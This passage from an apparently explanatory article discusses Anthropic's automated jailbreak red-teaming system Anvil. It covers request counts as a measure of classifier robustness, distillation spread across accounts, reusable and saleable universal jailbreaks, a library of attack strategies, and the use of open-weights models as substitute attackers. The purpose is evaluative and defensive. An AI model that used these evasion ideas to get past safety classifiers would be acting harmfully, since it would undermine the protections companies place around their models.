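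That calculation assumes a single account. Distillation campaigns spread their requests over thousands of accounts, so a higher request count does little to expose the attacker until the company connects them. Anthropic has also made attacks more expensive by charging, since 24 September, for some requests that its filters block before the model replies. KultureGeek points out that customers whose requests are blocked by mistake may find this hard to accept, although Anthropic puts the error rate of those filters below 0.1%.

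The number of requests mostly reflects how hard an attack is to discover. Once attackers have a working method, they can reuse or sell it, and the next leak may take only a few requests. Even 10,000 requests is little effort for finding a universal jailbreak if it then works on everything. A developer could also report how many requests an attack takes the second time, and how long the company needs to block it after its first use.

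Measuring how hard a classifier is to attack can be slow, because every new version needs a fresh attack. Anthropic shortened the process with a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. This cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and ranked the versions in the same order. But a classifier that resists every strategy in the library may still be vulnerable to a new one, so new strategies have to be added as attackers find them.

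### Dependence on the company and its model

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which built the attacker, the target and the classifiers, and decided whether it had met its own goal for automated red-teaming. This is normal in the industry, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much safety testing remains inside the companies that develop the models. Outsiders can run tests like the Italian institute's study of Fable 5, but they can't see the classifier scores that Anvil uses or compare their results with Anthropic's traffic.

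Severity is the hardest part for an outsider to check, because it depends on a judgement about how much a reply would help. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker reported a jailbreak soon after Fable 5 launched, and Anthropic said it wasn't a real one. A dispute like that affects one result, but the company's scoring affected all 24 results in the comparison with the bounties. Anthropic has published an early draft of a framework for rating jailbreaks, which would help most if outside experts used it to score human and automated attacks without knowing which were which.

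The number of requests Anvil needs for a successful attack also depends on the Claude model behind it. Anthropic found that stronger models generally made Anvil more successful. If a new model needs only a third as many requests, it will cancel out a classifier improvement that had tripled the number. Developers therefore have to retest safeguards whenever a better attacking model appears, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

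For now, outsiders would have trouble copying Anvil with Claude. When Anthropic switched on the attacking model's own safeguards, those safeguards blocked as many as 97% of the red-teaming sessions, and 85% of those at the first request. Someone without special access would need another model, perhaps a weaker one with open weights, and would probably need more requests than Anvil. The number of extra requests will fall as open models improve.
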